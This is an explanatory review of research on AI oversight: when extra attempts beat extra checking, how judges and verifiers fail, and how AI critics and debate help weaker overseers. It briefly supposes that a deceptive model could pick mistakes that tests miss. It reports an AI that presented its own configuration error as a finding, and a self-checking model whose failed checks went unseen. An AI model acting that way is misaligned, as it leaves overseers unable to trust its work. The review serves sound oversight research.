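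A different kind of check can catch errors that more checks of the same kind would miss. Dong tested a program that traces every number in a scientific report back to its source. The program caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data, but none of the 25 in which someone had changed both the data and the report so that they matched. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code.

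### Objections compared with ideas

Pooling objections is like having people brainstorm alone and then keeping every distinct idea. Reviewers who read separately can't talk each other out of an unusual objection, and the combined list includes faults that only one of them noticed.

A poor idea does no harm until somebody chooses it, but if one objection is enough to reject, a poor objection gets the work rejected immediately. An overseer can avoid this by sorting the objections before deciding.

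Telling valid objections from invalid ones should often be easier than choosing among ideas, which people did badly in the brainstorming experiments. Anyone can check an objection that comes with a counterexample or a failing input. But a complaint that a step needs more justification can't be checked this way, so deciding whether it is valid takes the same kind of judgment as choosing an idea.

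## Comparisons of generation and verification at a fixed budget

Every check uses computing power that could have produced another candidate. Most experiments so far don't account for this, because they fix the number of candidates and measure how much extra checking improves the choice. An overseer with enough computing power for a hundred runs also needs to know how much the result would improve if those runs produced more candidates instead.

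### When another attempt does harm

Extra attempts should work best where checking takes almost no compute, as with software that comes with tests. A model can keep writing programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this strategy has a limit even if writing the programs takes no compute.

The researchers had models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used the original tests as the verifier. They then used HumanEval+, a much more thorough set of tests, to check which passing programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the thorough tests. Some of these failures are debatable, since the task descriptions don't always cover unusual inputs. More attempts can't raise a model's accuracy above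 the share of its passing programs that are correct, which is its precision ceiling. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up on any budget. Many of the models couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

Extra attempts can also make the result worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct submission, subtracted a penalty for a false pass, and gave nothing if no program passed. If a passing program is correct with probability q and the penalty is L, submitting it earns on average

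q − L(1 − q)

which is positive only when q is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of four points, q has to be above 80%. At that penalty, five attempts or fewer were best for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. At high enough penalties, it was best not to try at all.

Programs that pass the tests on later attempts are more likely to be wrong, even though the hundredth attempt at a given task is as likely to be right as the first. This is because models solve easy tasks early, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. Then 99% of passing programs are correct on a task that the model solves 90% of the time, but only 17% are correct on a task that it solves 2% of the time.

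Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. When a model needed two attempts to get an answer past an automatic check, people judged 28% of the passing answers to be false passes. This rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Of two AI judges given the same task, one reported about half as many false passes as people did, and the other about a quarter as many. An overseer who learns that work passed a check should therefore ask how many attempts failed first.

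Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that voting among a model's answers can also become less accurate with more attempts when some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 85% of the time on half of them and 45% on the rest. One answer per question gives 65% accuracy overall, and a majority of five gives 69%. With more than five answers, overall accuracy falls towards 50%, because extra votes barely improve accuracy on the easy questions and keep lowering it on the hard ones.

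### Stronger generators and the same tests

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that wrong programs pass the tests more often when they come from better models. The share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the pattern was very consistent across 17 models. This appears to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that passing programs are more reliable when they come from better models.

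Both can be true because the percentages have different denominators. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If each writes 100 programs, 24 of the weak model's pass, 4 of them wrong, and 93 of the strong model's pass, 3 of them wrong. Wrong programs therefore make up 17% of the weak model's passing programs but only 3% of the strong model's.

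The strong model has an advantage here only because it is right more often, and that advantage could disappear if people give stronger models harder work. If both models were right half the time, false passes would make up 5% of the weak model's passing programs and 23% of the strong model's.

If a verifier gives scores, an overseer can adjust its passing threshold for a stronger generator. Iyengar compared how often wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its 8B version passed a fixed threshold on 19 reward models. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of them. When Iyengar set the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often on only 9, about what chance would give. An overseer who upgrades the generator should therefore measure the verifier again. A fixed set of tests has no threshold to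 adjust, so someone has to write better tests.

None of these models was trying to get wrong work past the tests. A deceptive model could choose mistakes that the tests miss, so it would probably have a higher false acceptance rate than those here.

### What a written check costs

Where no tests exist, a common way to check a solution is to have a model work through it in writing and give a verdict. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with self-consistency, which spends the whole budget on solutions and takes a vote. With S solutions and V checks of each, the cost is

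C = S(1 + cV)

where c is the length of a check relative to a solution. Self-consistency has V = 0, so it costs S. In the main experiment, the verifier was a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the researchers had trained to check solutions, and c was 2. The checks were longer than the solutions because the verifier analysed several steps before reaching a verdict.

Earlier studies compared voting and verification at the same number of solutions, which makes verification look more efficient than it is because it leaves out the computing power used for checks. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. But if a check takes twice as much computing power as a solution (c = 2), a solution with 32 checks takes as much as 65 unchecked ones, so the verifier used about 16 times as much computing power as the vote.

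When Singhi and colleagues counted all the computing power used and looked for the best number of checks, checking still needed 8 times as much computing power to match voting on MATH. With 128 times as much, it did 3.8% better than the best voting result. Results were similar for other models and tasks.

| Model | Questions | Computing power to draw level with voting | Gain over the best vote | Computing power for that gain |
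|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA Diamond | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. A gain of 3.8% is at most five of the 128 MATH problems, and 2.5% is fewer than two of the 64 GPQA questions. The compute that verification needed to match voting is better evidence, because voting was ahead at small budgets in all of these experiments.

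Checking helped most on hard problems, where it improved the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting. This is probably because a good verifier can find a right answer that is too rare to win a vote.

These results seem to favor generation over verification, but voting is itself a way of checking. It takes no extra compute, because the solutions already show which answers agree. Voting beat more compute-intensive checking until its benefits ran out at around 128 solutions. For the overseer in the opening example, this favors asking for a hundred solutions and counting the answers. An overseer of research proposals or full proofs has no short answers to count, so extra candidates are worth little without a way to choose among them.

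Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget, C, between generating solutions and writing checks of them. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. They conclude that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. A budget ten times as large would go to about 3.7 times as many solutions, with about 2.5 times as many checks of each.

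Even so, checking can take most of the budget. The total number of checks, S × V, grows about ninefold when the budget grows tenfold, much faster than the number of solutions. With eight checks per solution at c = 2, about 94% of the computing power goes to checking.

### Cheaper checks

A verifier can check a solution without writing out its reasoning. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to read a solution and return a single score. Scoring 32 solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 took 2% as much computing power as writing them. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning once per solution took over 50% more computing power than writing the solutions.

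The table gives success rates with 32 solutions per problem. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Most common answer | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

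On both sets of AIME problems, choosing answers by score alone did worse than counting votes, but weighting the votes by score did better than either. A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so a two-point lead is less than one problem, but the weighted vote also led on GPQA and on a fourth set of questions. An overseer can therefore improve on plain voting with almost no extra computation. Montgomery and colleagues found that combining scores with voting also beat written checks at small and moderate budgets, but written checks did better once the budget was large enough that further solutions added little.

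Asking the generator to choose among its own solutions also takes little compute, but it can be less accurate than taking the most common answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, had Qwen2.5 models write eight solutions and then pick the best. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking the most common answer from the same eight solutions scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on two sets of mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, differences that could be due to chance.

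Mirzaei also compared seven methods against repeated sampling with a vote, using the same number of generated tokens. No method was reliably better in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons showed a reliably worse result, all for methods that have the model inspect its own work. One of these methods has the model retry when it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried, and nothing in the output showed that the check had failed.

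The disadvantage of checking seems to shrink as models improve. In Mirzaei's experiments, picking caught up with counting as the models grew, though rewriting an answer after criticism still did worse at 7 billion parameters. In Singhi and colleagues' experiments, the larger Llama and the reasoning model needed only 4 times the computing power to catch up, compared with 8 to 64 times for the small models. They also found that training a small model to check cut the computing power it needed by a factor of up to 16. All of these models are old, so the exact multiples probably don't apply to current ones.

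### One judge or nine

Iyengar ran the most direct test of pooled verdicts on a fixed budget, using the same answers for every way of dividing the budget. The answers, generated by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the verdicts, given by eight AI judges, came from the data that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released with Weaver. Each judge call went to one of the eight judges at random, and an answer passed if it was accepted in a majority of its calls. The system then submitted one of the passing answers at random.

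| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine calls relative to one | 1.03× | 1.07× |
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls relative to one | 1.05× | 0.75× |
| Change in success from nine calls, same candidates (points) | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |
| Loss from always using one call, fixed budget (points) | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Loss from always using nine calls, fixed budget (points) | 1.7 | 3.8 |

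On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the extra calls increased the acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than that of correct ones. Voting lowers the precision ceiling when this happens, and it did so on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, the extra calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. The gain on GPQA was 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

The last two rows of the table count judge calls against the budget, with each call using as much of it as a solution. They compare each rule with the best division of the budget in hindsight, averaged over budgets from 16 to 1,024 runs. Always using nine calls per candidate was the worse rule on both datasets. Nine calls clearly help on GPQA if generating candidates uses none of the budget, but under a fixed budget they leave far fewer candidates to judge (6 instead of 30 with 60 runs). Always using one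 call also fell 2.6 points short of the best division on GPQA, so the best number of calls there depends on the budget.

The judges make different kinds of mistakes on different datasets. On MATH-500, a judge accepts a wrong answer 51% of the time on average. A third of the wrong answers fool at least six of the eight judges, and adding more votes makes these answers more likely to pass. On GPQA, a typical wrong answer fools fewer than half the judges, and Iyengar's estimates suggest that the judges' mistakes are closer to independent, so a majority vote often corrects an individual judge's mistake.

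Iyengar doesn't explain why the mistakes differ. Judges may often be guessing on hard science questions, and voting can average out guesses. A wrong solution to a competition problem, however, may contain an argument that convinces most models. The generator was also right about 78% of the time on MATH-500, so many of its mistakes could be ones that language models tend to make.

Average error rates poorly predict how much extra calls will help. When Iyengar applied the judges' average acceptance rates to every GPQA question, the predicted gain with 64 candidates was 10.0 points, about twice the actual gain. The judges' leniency varied between questions and was related to question difficulty. When the calculation used each question's own rates, from a separate set of labelled questions, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

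The best strictness for a check also depends on the number of candidates. Iyengar tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with an AI verifier that estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With one candidate, rejecting every fix rated below 50% cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier threw out correct fixes with nothing to replace them. The best plan used no check with one candidate, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. This scoring gives a rejected fix no more credit than a wrong one, whereas an overseer guarding against dangerous errors would prefer a rejection to a wrong fix.

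No fixed rule for dividing the budget did well everywhere. Iyengar adapted one rule from the growth rates reported by Singhi and colleagues. It nearly matched the best choice on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA. Iyengar's own method estimates the error rates from a small labelled sample, then calculates the best division of the budget. It came within 0.1 points of the best choice on both datasets, but it needs questions with known answers that resemble the work the overseer will check.

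### Mixing generators

An overseer can also spend part of the budget on a second generator, hoping it solves problems the first can't. On MATH, adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have raised the success rate by 5 points if the two had failed independently, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. The two models tended to struggle with the same problems (their solve rates had a correlation of 0.80), and on 38 of the 128 problems both failed at least 95% of the time.

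Larger and more varied collections have the same weakness. Iyengar examined 175 AI systems submitted to SWE-Bench Verified and found that all of them failed the same 26 of its 500 problems. Shared weaknesses therefore limit the benefit of pooling candidates as well as verdicts. Adding a generator or judge with the same weaknesses as the first wastes part of the budget, and an added judge can also make an overseer more confident in a wrong answer.

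Using the whole budget on the strongest model isn't always best either. On MATH, that rule lost about 12 points on average, mainly because at small budgets the overseer couldn't run the larger model even once. Several attempts by a smaller model did much better.

### Newer models and longer tasks

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal-budget comparison using Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, which are newer than the Llama models but still small. The system rewrites a solution as a series of steps, has AI judges check every step, and declines to answer if the steps don't pass. It gave an answer in 35% of attempts on 100 GPQA questions, and 87.6% of those answers were correct.

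The checking system wrote about as much text per question as eight solutions, so Gupta and colleagues compared it with a vote among eight solutions that gave an answer only when enough of them agreed. The vote also answered 35% of the questions and got 82.9% of those right. The 4.8-point difference in accuracy has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could easily be the more accurate one. A vote among thirty solutions did better than both, answering 41% of the questions with 92.7% accuracy, but it used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the checking system.

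Some of the checking budget went to attempts that ended before any judge read the solution. In a separate run of 100 problems with a smaller version of the system, 52 ended this way because the system failed to write the solution as valid steps. Gupta and colleagues might therefore have found a larger benefit from step-by-step checking with a more reliable system.

The budget can also be used to let the model think longer before it answers. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) reports that, on the mathematics problems tested, this was more efficient than checking afterwards. Reasoning models often reconsider their own steps, so longer thinking may include some checking, and the result isn't purely a case of generation outperforming verification.

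Experiments with stronger 2026 models mostly involve agents that carry out long computer tasks, where there is often no short answer to vote on. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt each task in Terminal-Bench V2 five times. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier to choose among the five attempts raised the success rate to 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible gain.

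Running the same check 16 times instead of once raised the verifier's accuracy at telling a successful run from a failed one only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to errors that the evaluations share on harder cases. Averaging three different criteria, such as whether the run met every requirement and whether its logs showed errors, gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any single criterion.

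Using a better verifier seems to help more than running one repeatedly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a verifier trained for the job, with only 4 billion parameters, reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% choosing among the same runs. The lead was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, at 78.0% to 75.8%.

Testing an AI's finished work can reveal more than reading a record of how it was done. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier that lists what a task requires and then tests the finished work against each item. They compared it with scoring the written record of each run, using GPT-5.6 Luna for both. On the 36 Terminal-Bench tasks where some of the five runs succeeded and others failed, testing chose correctly on 30 and scoring on 24. This difference may overstate the advantage of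 testing, because a task counted in full even if a successful run only tied for first place, and a verifier with only a few possible verdicts will produce more ties than one that gives fine-grained scores.

The verifier also caught an error in a program that had earned full marks on the benchmark for finding eigenvalues of matrices quickly. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a two-by-two matrix for which the program did not meet the task's stated requirement. The benchmark's correctness tests had used only one matrix of each size.

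Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier while it worked. The agent then completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. But it took about ten times as long as the agent without the verifier, which made only one attempt. Sun and colleagues leave equal-budget comparisons to future work, so it isn't clear whether several attempts without the verifier would have done as well. Even if one of those attempts had succeeded, the overseer would still have needed a way to identify it.

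## What systems in use show

Organizations that use AI for real work rarely keep a comparison group, so their results are harder to interpret than those of an experiment. But some run far more agents than the experiments did, and all must decide what to do with the work their models produce, whether or not anyone has time to check it.

### Ten thousand agents with a proof checker

Extra attempts are most useful when a near-perfect verifier rejects the bad ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an example from September 2026, when the company's AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The agents proved that they can, because a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time even if the fluid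 starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth.

OpenAI first assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Agents could communicate only within their own group. Some groups working on Navier–Stokes tried to prove that the equations never break down, and others tried to prove that they can. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem, the same question for fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Staff later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

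This resembles the hybrid groups of students, who worked alone before they met. But OpenAI describes only one such effort, with no smaller team or isolated groups for comparison, so it's unclear how much the number of agents or the sharing of insights contributed. The model was also much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched to a newer version partway through. A smaller team with the same model might have found the proof too.

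The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (units of text) across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. The cost of running the internal model may be quite different.

It is unclear how much of the approach came from the agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI got its direction from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing their work but says that rumors of a solution inspired its effort. It also says it can't rule out that its models were improved by de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products.

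Generation was the bottleneck here, whoever deserves the credit. The search took 88 hours and the Lean stage took 17. Much of the Lean stage was probably generation too, because an AI had to write the formal version before the checker could accept it.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Scientific American reports that this "all but guarantees" that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, and Quanta Magazine reports that it gives mathematicians confidence in the result. Because Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs, the precision ceiling is close to 100%, and the number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter. With ordinary software tests, by contrast, a program that passes after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong.

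People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem about differences may then be true for a reason its author never thought of. A theorem can also assume something impossible, and then any conclusion follows. Reviewers also need to check that the file contains no unexpected axioms and no placeholders for missing steps.

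Pooling Lean's verdicts can't catch a badly written theorem statement, because Lean would give the same verdict on the same file every time. Extra attempts at a proof can make such a statement more dangerous, because if it has an easy proof that nobody intended, thousands of agents are likely to find that proof. Having several people read the statement separately and look into any objection would help more. Reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof, although the readers may have to follow a long chain of definitions.

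The Navier–Stokes problem has a precise official formulation with four statements, A to D, which makes a mistake of this kind less likely. Proving A or B would show that the equations never break down under the stated conditions, while proving C or D would show that they can. OpenAI's agents proved C and D for a fluid under an outside force. That settles the official problem, but the case without an outside force needs a separate theorem. Lean can check a proof of any of these statements, but not which statement people care about most.

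### Code that people have to review

Most software has no equivalent of Lean. Tests catch some faults, and people often read each change before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results by following 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

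| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total output of changes grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, but output grew faster than either.

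The company pooled AI and human reviews on more changes, but AI reviews also replaced some human ones. Before the goal, at most 19% of changes had both kinds of review. By the end, at least 52% did, since the share with AI review and the share with human review add up to 152%. Over the same period, the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and AI-written changes didn't seem to lead to extra bug fixes. This is weak reassurance, because a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people were examining a smaller share of the code.

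The study has a good comparison for output but not for review. He et al. compared developers before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. They mainly estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The raw figure of 2.09 also includes changes that affected the whole company. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Review changed across the company at the same time, so nobody can tell how quality would have changed if people had kept reviewing 89% of the code.

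Human checking limited how much code people could vouch for, but not how much the company added. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and automatically approve some changes.

Public AI projects give some evidence on whether this is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate was below 30% for people who run fleets of agents. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so their earlier habits probably explain part of the difference.

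### Code that people have to release

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and giving it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

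The drop from 180% to 30% arises partly because the figures cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. The 30% therefore covers only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. Those tools raised coding activity by 140%, so a large gap remains.

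Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra output from AI is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration) and both start at 1, the model gives

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

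Tripling the amount of code then raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The comparison group is fairly convincing evidence that AI increased coding much more than releases, although developers chose when to adopt the tools. It doesn't show that checking was the main reason for the gap. Deciding what to build, polishing it and launching it are human bottlenecks too, and some of the extra code may have been less useful.

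Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose on most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any. These figures have no comparison group, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't discovered them yet. If users missed good apps, the limit was selection rather than generation.

### A conference with twice as many papers

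The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its last two editions. For 2027, its public list contained 1,665. The selection committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if only one member read each paper.

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important questions, even for authors who don't understand the results. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and feared it couldn't discuss them properly. It limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public with the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but reviewers should not let it replace their own judgment.

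STOC is therefore restricting generation as well as allowing more help with checking. The cap limits the number of submissions, and the video makes each one more work to submit. The video also gives reviewers a quick but imperfect check. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This could exclude a correct and important AI proof that its authors can't explain. The committee has a reason to accept that risk, because the conference also exists for researchers to meet and learn from each other.

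We can't tell from the figures how much of the increase AI caused or how good the extra papers are. Two other theory conferences grew by 50% and 66%, so the increase isn't limited to STOC, but researchers at all three gained access to the same AI tools. STOC also changed its rules for the same edition, so we can't know how many papers it would have received under the old ones. It treats papers without a video as withdrawn, which may reduce the final count. STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

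The committee was worried about being limited by checking. Formal proofs could ease part of that problem, since Lean can confirm that a result is correct. But the committee also has to choose the most important results, and Lean can't help with that.

### Research without a proof checker

In other research, either generation or checking can be the limit. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that asked agents to invent a machine learning technique, which was compared with a technique that people had published and the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the published technique's improvement in performance, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A better judge would not have closed this gap, because even the best results fell far short. The standard is demanding, though, since researchers tend to publish the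 techniques that worked.

AI agents were also weak at producing new ideas in a much larger study. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research, but it was less novel than human work and the agents still needed human guidance. The lower novelty fits the experiments in which adding agents did little to widen the range of ideas.

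Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the best models met 65% of the criteria the group applies to its employees. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Setting the limit too low was a failure of generation, but a competent check of the results should have caught it.

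Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees either.

These tests measure finished work against what one organization expects of its staff. They don't compare extra attempts with extra checks, so they can't show which would have helped more. But checking limits how much time the models save. Epoch has partly automated basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on its first try. For most other tasks, a person still has to find and fix each mistake before Epoch can use the result.

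## Tests of oversight methods that combine several AI judgments

Epoch's staff could spot the mistakes in the models' work because they knew that work well. An overseer who knows less than the system can collect just as many AI judgments but has a harder time telling which to believe.

### AI critics

Two OpenAI studies tested a method in which an AI critic lists the faults in a piece of work and a person then decides which are real. Both studies used models that are now very old.

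Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarize texts and to criticize summaries. People who could see eight AI critiques reported about 50% more faults in summaries than people who saw none. To test whether the critiques led people to real faults, the researchers had writers plant a flaw in some of the summaries. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the reported faults valid with the critiques and 73% without them, so the additional reports were about as good as the rest.

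The models could also detect more flaws than they could explain. When the researchers used a model's own flaw scores to choose among its answers, they got better answers than when they used its written critiques. This difference was not clearly smaller in larger models. That is a problem for a weak overseer, who can check a specific objection but not a bare score.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in ChatGPT's programs so that raters could check whether each critique caught a known bug. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time, although contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

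The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The difference suggests that the critic's objections helped identify the answers most worth a second look. It doesn't mean that the critic quadrupled the number of faults found, because the 24% covers only answers to which it objected.

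Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing one by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than contractors working without CriticGPT.

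The critics did not significantly help contractors with hard competition programming problems. For each problem, the researchers sampled ChatGPT's attempts until they had one program that worked and one that didn't, then gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. The researchers suspect that the critics didn't help because finding the programs took many samples, while each program got only one critique. An overseer who searches through many candidates may therefore need to generate more critiques.

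### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two copies of a strong model argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Debate can work only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Some experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This version is harder for debate to beat, because a judge who trusts a good model will usually be right.

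*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model first decided for itself whether the answer was right, then argued for its verdict. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had tested the claims themselves.

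| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate (points) | Judge tests claims, consultancy | Judge tests claims, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
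| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the gain came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the later speeches, the scores barely changed and the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the answers. A single independent check therefore worked about as well as a full debate and used less computing power.

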